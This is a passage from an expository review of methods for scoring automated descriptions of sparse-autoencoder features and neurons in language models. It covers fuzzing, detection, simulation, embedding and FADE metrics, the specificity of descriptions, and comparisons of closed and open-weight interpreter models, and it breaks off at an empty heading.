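Fuzzing and detection scores also depend partly on the scorer. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores to the same descriptions, so a low score may mean that the description is poor or that the scorer couldn't apply it. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar ranges of scores on these two tests, but Claude's average score was higher on simulation, which is harder.

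### Surprisal and embedding

For two other scores, Paulo and colleagues give every excerpt a number without asking a language model for an answer. They then check whether activating excerpts tend to get higher numbers than the others.

Surprisal scoring starts from the idea that a good description should make activating text easier to predict. A base model (one trained only to continue text) processes an excerpt twice, once after the description and once after the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences". The excerpt's number is

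log *p*(excerpt | description) − log *p*(excerpt | stock phrase)

Suppose the description is "text related to banking", and the excerpt is about a bank's branches. The excerpt's log-probability might be −40 after the description and −46 after the stock phrase, a difference of 6. For an excerpt about gardening, the two values might be −50 and −49, a difference of −1. The method requires a scorer that provides the probability of every input token. Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B.

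Embedding scoring works like a search engine. A small model with 400 million parameters turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for the description, phrased as a search query. The excerpt's score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. This method takes the least compute, and a model with 7 billion parameters did not do noticeably better.

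Both methods turn these numbers into a score using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen activating excerpt has a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one. If two activating excerpts have similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, and two non-activating excerpts have 0.6 and 0.2, the activating excerpt is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. As with balanced accuracy, guessing gives 0.5.

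van der Ben and colleagues also use AUC for detection and fuzzing, where Paulo and colleagues count correct answers. Two papers can therefore report a "detection score" for the same feature and mean different quantities.

Embeddings capture what a text is about, so they are a poor test for descriptions of grammar. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on the word "plus", and its description mentions logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator used this description to correctly pick out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, and the simulation score was 0.73. But that sentence doesn't resemble a phrase about conjunctions, and the embedding score was 0.43, slightly worse than chance.

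### What yes/no scores leave out

All four of these scores treat a feature as either active or inactive in each excerpt, so they ignore how strongly it responds. This matters for features like the Arabic-script feature in *Towards Monosemanticity*. "Arabic script" describes its strong activations very well but its weak ones poorly, and a yes/no test that draws equal numbers of excerpts from each tenth of the activation range gives strong and weak activations the same weight.

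In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested how much such choices matter, using neurons whose function they already knew. These included the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They paired every neuron with every candidate description and checked whether a given score ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones. On their measure, a perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets close to 0.

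Plain correlation did best, averaging 0.88, while balanced accuracy reached 0.80 and AUC 0.77. Oikarinen and colleagues think yes/no scores do worse because they discard information about how strongly a neuron activates, and because no single cutoff for "active" suits every neuron. However, correlation reached only 0.66 on a top-and-random sample, so how researchers choose the test text seems to matter at least as much as whether they ask for numbers or yes/no answers.

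A second experiment suggests why. Oikarinen and colleagues took a correct description and doubled the number of inputs it covered by adding random ones, which should lower any sensible score. Plain correlation fell noticeably for more than 99% of the neurons, but balanced accuracy did so for only 54%, AUC for 59% and top-and-random correlation for 60%.

Suppose a rare feature is active in one text out of 1,000, and its description covers that text and one other. The description is wrong about half of the texts it covers, but it is right about 998 of the 999 inactive texts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. A detection test with 100 random inactive texts would include the wrongly covered one only about one time in ten.

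The yes/no approach doesn't fully solve the problem that motivated it, as EleutherAI acknowledged in its original post. Plain correlation over a large random sample would be a better test, but for rare features it would require simulating thousands of excerpts per feature, which researchers were trying to avoid.

### Do the scores agree?

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 descriptions of features in Gemma 2 9B. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the descriptions. The last column comes from a separate comparison with human ratings of 81 descriptions.

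| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores correlate well because both depend on finding the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal scores correlate even better, and both methods work on whole excerpts. Detection also works on whole excerpts, and its scores correlate better with those two than with simulation. The correlation between simulation and surprisal is only 0.15, so the choice between them would largely determine which descriptions score well.

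For example, one feature in layer 8 is active on the verb in phrases like "this is technically correct syntax". Its description, which is about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In the fuzzing test, the scorer saw brackets around "is" and correctly judged that they fit the description. The detection test had no brackets, and almost any English excerpt contains a verb of this kind. The scorer rejected some excerpts that activated the feature and accepted others that didn't. The description identifies the right kind of word but doesn't help predict when that word activates the feature.

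Another feature in the same layer scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Its description is about web addresses that contain query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. This is enough for fuzzing, where the marked tokens are either part of a link or very probably not. The simulator, however, has to decide which pieces of a long address activate the feature, and the description doesn't specify them. These two features support Paulo and colleagues' recommendation to use more than one score.

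### Do people agree with the scores?

For the human ratings in the table, people rated how well each description fitted at least five excerpts, out of about 700 in total. The scale ran from 1, for a description unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that describes the activation of the tokens. Fuzzing came closest to the human ratings at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

With only 81 descriptions, the differences among those three could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the two scores that take less compute is probably real. Fuzzing may also have had a small advantage, since the top rating is about tokens and fuzzing tests tokens. The result is hard to reconcile with that of van der Ben and colleagues, who found fuzzing unreliable under every change they made to the pipeline, including rewording the description, and detection the most stable score.

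Lee and colleagues found a clearer disagreement between human ratings and simulation scores. Five of them rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them, using neurons that OpenAI's method had already described fairly well. With OpenAI's prompt, GPT-3.5's descriptions averaged 3.49 and GPT-4's averaged 4.37. On neurons chosen in the same way, the simulation score was 0.242 for GPT-3.5's descriptions and 0.228 for GPT-4's.

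More recent checks are more favorable to automated scoring, although they measure different things. In *C²R* (2026), a study of a new way to train SAEs, three people did the scorer's prediction task for 30 SAE units. GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that a small modern model can stand in for a human scorer. The agreement doesn't show whether the descriptions are good, because a person and a model can both apply a bad description in the same way.

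In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with SAE experience rated the plausibility of descriptions of 40 features. The study's automated score covers a feature's function and is not one of the five above. It agreed with one researcher about whether the description passed in 38 of the 40 cases, and with the other in 37. Raw agreement is easier to reach if most of the descriptions are good.

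Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking people whether a description fits a neuron's strongest examples measures only recall. Their example is a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on pictures of bears, monkeys or flamingos. "Pet" is the correct description, but "animal" fits every activating picture just as well, and a person who saw only those pictures would have no reason to rate it lower.

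## What makes a description specific enough, and how is that tested?

The difference between the descriptions "pet" and "animal" only matters for inputs that leave the neuron inactive. Features in language models have the same problem. EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

A description is too broad if it covers text on which the feature is inactive, and too narrow if it misses text on which the feature is active. For a feature that is active on "stop" after a negation such as "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers "bus stop", and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". "Requests to stop doing something" is both too broad and too narrow, because it covers "please stop shouting", which doesn't activate the feature, and misses "the rain won't stop", which does.

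If a description is too narrow, any good sample of text that activates the feature will include examples the description doesn't fit. A description that is too broad is harder to detect, because the test needs text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature.

### Why random text is a weak test

SAE features are rarely active, so a random sample of non-activating excerpts can be about almost anything. Paulo and colleagues point out that such a sample will rarely contain the token a feature responds to, so it can't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in a certain context.

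Suppose "stop" occurs once in every 10,000 tokens. If a test uses 100 random non-activating excerpts of 32 tokens each, or 3,200 tokens in total, there is about a three in four chance that none of them contains "stop". In that case, the description "the word 'stop'" would score as well as the correct one.

A description can get a good score even if it makes visible mistakes on random text. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 texts activate the feature, and a description matches 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875. But 5% of 99,900 is 4,995, so the description matches 5,075 texts in total, and only 80 of them, or 1.6%, activate the feature.

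That last figure is the description's precision. In general,

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of texts that activate the feature, *r* is the share of those that the description accepts, and *f* is the share of the other texts that it accepts. When π is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*, which barely affects balanced accuracy once it is small:

| Non-activating texts accepted | Balanced accuracy | Wrongly accepted texts | Precision |
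|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.875 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.895 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.900 | about 100 | 44% |

Precision rises almost thirtyfold from the top row to the bottom, while balanced accuracy rises by 0.025.

How specific a description needs to be depends on its use. If someone already knows that the feature is active and wants to know why, "the word 'stop'" is a roughly correct answer. Someone who uses a description to predict where a feature will be active needs high precision. With the description in the top row, more than 98% of those predictions would be wrong.

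### Harder counterexamples

Replacing random text with text that activates a similar feature can make the test stricter. Larger SAEs tend to split a general feature into several narrower ones, so a feature often has close neighbors. EleutherAI looked for these neighbors by finding SAE units whose directions had a high cosine similarity to that of the feature under test. If a neighbor responds to "bus stop" and "truck stop", its examples would show that the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for the feature under test.

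Specificity is hard to test because two similar features can be active on the same text. EleutherAI's version of the test didn't fully account for this, so EleutherAI left the results out of its main findings. Still, Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions were not specific enough to tell a feature from its close neighbors.

Counterexamples can also come from sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, searched for such sentences and found that they disproved descriptions more effectively. Testing with them also revealed biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tended to be too broad.

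A third option is to edit text that activates the feature. EleutherAI suggested replacing the active token with a synonym that doesn't activate it, or changing the surrounding words. For example, changing "don't stop" to "don't quit" would show whether a description based on meaning is accurate enough. Asking a language model to write near misses from scratch is less promising, because EleutherAI found that models aren't good at consistently writing text that almost contains a concept.

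Scores from tests made up of near misses aren't comparable with scores from random text. A description that doesn't distinguish "don't stop" from "bus stop" might fail half of such a test and still be accurate on nearly all ordinary text. The stricter test is better for choosing between two descriptions, but it doesn't give a description's precision over a whole corpus unless the researcher also knows how common the near misses are.

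### Writing new text from the description

In a generation test, a language model reads the description and writes sentences that should activate the feature, and the subject model then processes them. If the description is "the word 'stop'", some of the sentences will probably be about buses or full stops, and the feature will stay inactive for those.

EleutherAI tested 300 descriptions of features in a GPT-2 SAE by having a model write ten sentences from each one. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the sentences did not activate the feature. The model that wrote the sentences may have caused some of these failures, but EleutherAI also suspected that many descriptions left out context the feature needs to activate.

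This test is good at detecting descriptions that are too broad but bad at detecting ones that are too narrow. All ten sentences written from "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate the feature, but the result wouldn't show that "stop" after "won't" activates it too. The broad description would also pass if a model asked for sentences with "stop" happened to write "Don't stop now!" most of the time.

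### Anthropic's graded rubric

Templeton and colleagues needed a test for abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, where no simple rule says which tokens belong to the concept. They had Claude 3 Opus read text on which a feature was active and grade how well the description fitted:

- **0:** the concept is irrelevant to the whole passage, compared with ordinary internet text.
- **1:** the concept is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words.
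- **2:** the concept is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them.
- **3:** the description cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because their meanings seemed straightforward. Strong activations fitted the descriptions very well, and weaker ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure responds weakly to mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through. Randomly selected SAE features also got better grades than randomly selected neurons.

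Templeton and colleagues call this a measure of specificity, by which they mean the specificity of the feature rather than the description. It tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. For the description, this is closer to recall, the share of activating text that the description fits. Claude 3 Opus graded only activating text, so a description that was somewhat too broad could still score well. For example, "famous bridges" fits every passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, although a strict grader might give it a 2.

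To find out whether a description is too broad, researchers have to check whether the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues call this sensitivity and found it harder to measure than specificity, partly because it's difficult to produce text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature for every version. They warn that many other features may represent something more specific than their top examples suggest, in which case text chosen to fit the description wouldn't reliably activate them.

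### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

FADE, the evaluation method by Puri and colleagues, combines a generation test with ratings of natural text. Each of its measures can detect a different kind of mismatch between a feature and its description.

**Clarity** uses sentences that a language model writes from the description and compares them with random sentences from a corpus. If *a*₍c₎ is the feature's activation on a written sentence and *a*₍n₎ its activation on a random one, then

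clarity = | 2 × P(*a*₍c₎ > *a*₍n₎) − 1 |

where P is the share of all pairs in which the written sentence has the higher activation. Clarity is 1 if the written sentences always win and 0 if they win half the time. Ties need to count as half a win, or a feature that was inactive on every sentence would get a perfect score.

Under that rule, if a feature is rare enough that none of the random sentences activate it, its clarity equals the share of written sentences that do. For example, if two of four written sentences activate the feature, those two score higher than every random sentence and the other two tie with every random sentence, so P is 0.75 and clarity is 0.5.

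**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural text. The researchers sample texts that activate the feature most strongly and texts from lower in its activation range, and a language model rates whether each text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. They drop the "partly" group and compare the activations of the other two.

**Purity** uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. Imagine going through the texts from the highest activation down. At each step *j*, precision *pⱼ* is the share of texts so far that express the concept, and recall *rⱼ* is the share of all concept texts found so far. Purity is the average precision:

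purity = Σ (*rⱼ* − *rⱼ*₋₁) × *pⱼ*

Suppose a feature has activations of 9 and 8 on two unrelated texts, 7 and 5 on the only two texts that express the concept, and 0 on 96 others. Each concept text has a higher activation than 96 of the 98 other texts and a lower one than the remaining 2, so responsiveness is (96 − 2)/98, or 0.96. When the texts are ranked by activation, precision is 1/3 at the first concept text and 2/4 at the second, so purity, the average of the two, is 0.42. The feature responds to the concept, but more strongly to something the description doesn't mention.

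Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in years of experience under one's belt, but was described only as "belt". Sentences written from that description could be about leather belts or seat belts, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that strongly activated the feature contained the word and very few of the others did.

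The other measures do catch some overly broad descriptions, such as another feature's description that scored low on both responsiveness and purity. Whether they catch one probably depends on how often ordinary text fits the description. Belts are rare in a random sample, so a description can be much too broad about belts without visibly affecting the scores. A description that covers a common topic will soon match texts that don't activate the feature, which lowers them.

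Leaving out the partly matching texts may hide more of the problem. When GPT-4o rated texts against Neuronpedia's descriptions, it judged 19,716 to be clear matches and 24,766 to be partial ones. FADE drops the partial matches, which were more than half of the texts with any trace of the concept. One reason to drop them is that other models often disagreed with GPT-4o about partial matches, but a slightly inaccurate description is also most likely to fail on these texts.

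FADE can reveal errors that a simulation score misses. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B with the best simulation scores. These had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and their purity was worse.

### Are larger SAEs harder to describe?

The belt feature seems to fit a common pattern. Puri and colleagues compared descriptions of neurons in Gemma 2 2B with descriptions of SAE features from the same model. The SAE features scored higher on responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61) but lower on clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Many of the SAE feature descriptions were close to the right concept but too imprecise for a model to write text that activated the feature.

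The problem was worse in a larger SAE:

| Source of descriptions | SAE units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

They attribute this to larger SAEs dividing concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the interpreter to identify and express the exact concept. However, Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more features had higher scores.

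The choice of test could account for much of this disagreement. Paulo and colleagues relied mainly on tests with random non-activating text. As features become more specific, their activating texts have more in common and are easier to tell from random text, so an approximate description is enough to pass these tests. But a model needs the details to write new text that activates such a feature. Clarity, the measure that depends on those details, fell most in the larger SAE, by 0.11 for one set of descriptions and 0.14 for the other.

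This can't be the whole explanation, because responsiveness and purity, which use natural text, also fell a little. The two groups studied different subject models and wrote their descriptions differently. But Paulo and colleagues themselves warn that methods depending too heavily on activating text will become less precise as SAEs grow. A high detection score for a very large SAE is therefore weak evidence that its descriptions are specific.

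### Descriptions in a structured language

Ordinary English makes it easy to be vague. *Semantic Regexes* has the interpreter write in a small formal language, loosely modeled on the search patterns that programmers use. It has three basic elements:

- A **symbol** matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A **lexeme** matches the forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
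- A **field** matches a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

The interpreter can put these elements in sequence, list them as alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics. EleutherAI's feature would be written as `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`. The interpreter has to choose between the exact word, its variants and the wider category, a choice that an English description can leave unstated.

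The structured descriptions improved measured accuracy only slightly. With GPT-4o mini as both interpreter and scorer, they beat descriptions from OpenAI's older prompt on clarity for all three SAEs in the study. The study also established that they were no more than 5% worse than ordinary English descriptions in general on clarity for all three SAEs, and on detection and responsiveness for one SAE each. It did not establish this for fuzzing or purity.

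The structured descriptions were shorter and more consistent. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for descriptions from the marked-text prompt and 55 for those from OpenAI's prompt. When the interpreter saw different random samples of the same feature's examples, it wrote an identical structured description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for OpenAI's prompt and 0% for the marked-text prompt. Consistent wording makes it easier to notice that two features do the same thing.

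The study also tested whether people could use the descriptions, which is less common. Twenty-four AI experts read descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features and, for each feature, wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss, so people scored higher if they could tell what fell just outside the pattern. On nine of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the structured description as with the English one.

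One feature responds to variants of "expected to". Its English description included the detail that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant took this literally and offered a sentence about the *meaning* of "expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence strongly activated the feature. The detail was true of most examples, but the feature could activate without it.

Ma and colleagues also used a structured format, which breaks a description into components, and revised the descriptions by exploring a tree of alternatives. They report that both changes improved the descriptions.

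### Several descriptions for one neuron

No single short description fits a neuron with several unrelated meanings, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes each meaning separately. One language model writes a long first draft that keeps every plausible pattern, and a second splits this draft into simple conditions. Software groups similar conditions, and a third model revises a description for each group, using earlier attempts and their scores as feedback.

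Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B ended up with an average of about five descriptions, and neurons in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B with two or three. Revising the descriptions raised their score, which measures how well they predict activations, by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 9 of Gemma, for example, it rose from 0.54 to 0.62. Most of the improvement came within five rounds.

The baseline for these gains is the same pipeline without the revision step. Both versions had the same number of descriptions per neuron, so the comparison shows that revision helps, but not how much splitting a neuron's meanings into separate descriptions helps. Some of the gain may come from fitting the descriptions to the score, since the goal of revision is to raise it.

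Splitting also has a cost in readability. A person who sees the neuron activate now has to work out which of five descriptions applies.

### Agents that test and revise a draft

An agent can look for counterexamples to its own description. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if its description is right, and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It scores the description on seven measures, looks at where it did worst and proposes a revision, up to four times. If two quite different descriptions do equally well, it reports that the feature probably has several meanings.

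For one feature, the first description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the text also had to be in informal French, which the original examples should have revealed. All four revisions mentioned French and ranked above the first description.

The overall results are less convincing than they look, because each original description competed against up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A revision ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which are both close to chance, and for 64% with GPT-4o mini, which is well below it. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than the revision from any single round.

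A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on text that the agent hadn't used. Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison was closer to this, and their agent scored slightly below the standard pipeline, though they found the agent's descriptions generally shorter and easier to read. The agent's wrong descriptions tended to be too specific, while the standard pipeline's were often vague but roughly correct.

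Specificity matters more for abstract labels. The label "reasoning" could fit all of a feature's top examples and still be far too broad. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* argues that SAE features that seem to represent reasoning may instead track simpler cues that often accompany it, and calls for attempts to disprove such labels.

### When more precision makes a description harder to use

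An accurate description can still be unhelpful. The structured language in *Semantic Regexes* allows `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])`, which is valid but harder to understand than "the word 'German' in text about Germany". For features with many unrelated meanings, the interpreter sometimes produced a long list of alternatives, including "by", "last", "then", an opening parenthesis and an arrow. Such a list may record the examples accurately, but it gives a reader no general idea of what the feature does.

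Short descriptions can also omit useful detail. In the user study, `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write just "Monday", which only weakly activated the feature. The English version, about days that indicate specific events, led them to write longer phrases, which worked much better. Another structured description, `[:field musician:]`, was meant to cover names like Taylor Swift but also seems to cover the word "guitarist".

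Language models can have trouble with careful descriptions too. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to describe 27 features, using their own test prompts and accounting for edge cases. The researchers' descriptions averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for the standard pipeline, and had the best overall score on only one feature. For a feature that responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the researchers listed all three phrases and specified which word in each was active. Their description scored 59%, while the pipeline's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

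The longer description covers everything the shorter one does, so a scorer that applied both correctly should have found at least as many activating texts with the longer one. The two extra phrases are also too rare in random text to cause many false alarms. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confused the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring description would discard the more complete one.

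## Do closed models write better descriptions than open-weight models?

Interpreters are hard to rank because a description's score also depends on the scorer, the model that tests it, which can misread a careful description. Two studies have each published scores for closed and open-weight interpreters on the same test. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B came out level. In the other, GPT-4o beat Llama 3.3 70B by a fair margin on one measure and narrowly on two more. All four models date from 2024, and in each study the choice of scorer may have favored one of the interpreters.

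### Claude and Llama

EleutherAI compared interpreters in its July 2024 post by having each model describe 350 features of a GPT-2 SAE. One of the researchers also described 35 by hand. EleutherAI concluded that open models wrote and scored descriptions reasonably well, but "somewhat worse" than closed models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores appear only in charts, so the size of the gap is unclear.

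The later paper by Paulo and colleagues, much the same group, does give numbers. These are the medians:

| Interpreter | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Baseline: a random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

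Claude and the larger Llama differ by 0.01 on three of the four scores, and Llama is ahead on one of those three. Scores vary far more from feature to feature. The middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.68 to 0.84 for Claude and from 0.67 to 0.86 for Llama. With that much spread and about 500 features, two equally good interpreters could easily differ by 0.01 by chance.

Claude's lead of 0.03 on the embedding score is harder to attribute to chance. Neither Anthropic nor Meta made the small model that computes this score, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to favor either interpreter. But the score is higher for descriptions that resemble the excerpts, so Claude may lead because its descriptions match the topic of the text more closely, even if they don't predict the feature any better.

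The human descriptions cover only 100 features, so their medians are less certain. These descriptions match those of the two larger models on fuzzing and detection, but on simulation they score 0.06 higher than Claude's, several times the gap between Claude and Llama. Simulation requires the scorer to find the exact tokens that activate the feature, and a person may be better at noting which tokens those are. If so, both models miss some of the same detail, which the yes/no tests, fuzzing and detection, don't reveal.

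The second study used Gemma 2 9B as its subject model instead of the much smaller GPT-2, replaced Llama 3 70B with Llama 3.1 70B, and used more excerpts per feature. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap, and neither study varied them one at a time.

Paulo and colleagues had also spent much of the time in between adjusting their prompts with Llama as the interpreter. They acknowledge that Claude's descriptions might have been better if they had optimized the prompts for Claude. Because the prompts were tuned for Llama, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to run the pipeline with Llama, but it may understate what Claude can do.

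The scores are close enough that people have interpreted them differently. Puri and colleagues cite the 2024 version of the paper as evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet performs best.

### GPT-4o and Llama

Puri and colleagues had six models describe SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and scored the descriptions with FADE. FADE's clarity score depends on whether new text written from a description activates the feature, while its responsiveness and purity scores use natural text.

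| Interpreter | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

GPT-4o leads the largest Llama by 0.07 on clarity, 0.02 on responsiveness and 0.03 on purity. A rough calculation shows which of these gaps could be chance. *Semantic Regexes* reports a standard deviation of 0.39 for the clarity of English descriptions of features in SAEs of the same kind. With 1,000 features per interpreter, the difference between two average clarity scores would then have a standard error of

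0.39 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.017

The clarity gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The other two gaps are probably real but small, at two to three times their standard errors.

This conflicts less with what Paulo and colleagues found than it appears to, because an approximate description is often enough for detection and fuzzing, but not for clarity. GPT-4o and Claude might therefore both write somewhat more specific descriptions than Llama without scoring much higher on detection. Paulo and colleagues didn't measure clarity, so nobody knows whether Claude would have scored highest on it.

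The choice of evaluator could also explain the difference. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write new text from each description and to rate natural text, so an OpenAI model tested both OpenAI's and Meta's descriptions. If GPT-4o mini interprets GPT-4o's phrasing more accurately than Llama's, the text it writes from GPT-4o's descriptions would activate the features more often and raise GPT-4o's clarity score, even if a person would find both models' descriptions equally informative.

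The prompt may also have suited the OpenAI models, since the group refined it with the help of FADE, which usually used GPT-4o mini as the evaluator. This concern is weaker than the one about Claude, because the paper doesn't suggest that Llama would have done better with a different prompt.

### Prompts can matter more than models

The descriptions by Puri and colleagues scored 0.57 for clarity, against 0.43 for those then on Neuronpedia. That gap is twice the size of the one between GPT-4o and Llama. Puri and colleagues call the differences between their pipeline and Neuronpedia's minor, but if a different model wrote Neuronpedia's descriptions, part of the gap with Neuronpedia may come from the interpreter.

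The effect of worked examples is easier to isolate because that test changed only the prompt. Adding 20 examples raised clarity by 0.08, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and Llama. Giving Llama more examples might not close that gap, because GPT-4o would presumably improve with them too.

A stronger model seems to help most when the prompt is poor. *Semantic Regexes* compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o on 520 features of a GPT-2 SAE, using three ways of writing descriptions. In each cell below, the first score is for GPT-4o mini and the second for GPT-4o:

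| Prompt | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's older prompt | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.73 → 0.84 |
| Marked text | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Structured language | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.68 → 0.74 |

The stronger model raised clarity by 0.14 with OpenAI's older prompt but by only 0.02 with the marked-text prompt. The smaller model with the marked-text prompt also scored higher on clarity (0.71) than the larger one with the older prompt (0.59). Similarly, in the earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on neurons, GPT-4's lead disappeared with a simpler prompt.

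With GPT-4o, clarity rose by 0.14 for one of the three methods and barely changed for the other two. That gain is about six standard errors over 520 features, so the clarity figures don't support the claim in *Semantic Regexes* that the gains are uniform across the methods and well within the noise. The paper's main point still holds, because the structured and marked-text descriptions rank much the same with either model.

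GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini as the scorer too, so the table can't show how much of each change came from the descriptions. The drop in the fuzzing score from 0.89 to 0.85 with marked text could mean that GPT-4o wrote worse descriptions or that it scored more strictly.

### Size and openness

The closed and open models in both studies differ in size, training and compression. These differences affect a model's answers, while an open license doesn't in itself make a model worse at describing text.

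Open models often differ more from each other than from closed ones. In the FADE comparison, the smallest Llama scored 0.15 lower than the largest on clarity and 0.35 lower on purity, and it often failed to answer in the required format. Paulo and colleagues found that going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised fuzzing scores by 0.06 and detection scores by 0.04, while switching from the larger Llama to Claude changed each by 0.01.

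Size isn't a complete explanation either. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.51 on clarity and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50, although the larger model did better on the other two measures. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't compare GPT-4o or Claude with an open model of the same size. GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, still led the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 0.04 on clarity and tied with it on responsiveness and purity.

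The open models were also mostly tested in compressed form, which can make a model slightly less accurate. Puri and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B in a 4-bit version, which stores each weight in about a quarter of the usual space so that the model fits on less hardware. Paulo and colleagues did the same with Llama 3.1 70B in most of their tests. Neither group reports how the uncompressed version would have scored. The comparison is realistic, because most people who run such a model on their own machines would compress it too, but it doesn't show how well an open model could do at its best.

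Neither comparison includes the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released alongside the 70-billion-parameter model. The results therefore compare leading closed models with mid-sized open-weight ones. Fine-tuning could also change the results. Puri and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama that Dami Choi and colleagues had trained to describe neurons outperformed GPT-4o mini.

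### Closed and open scorers

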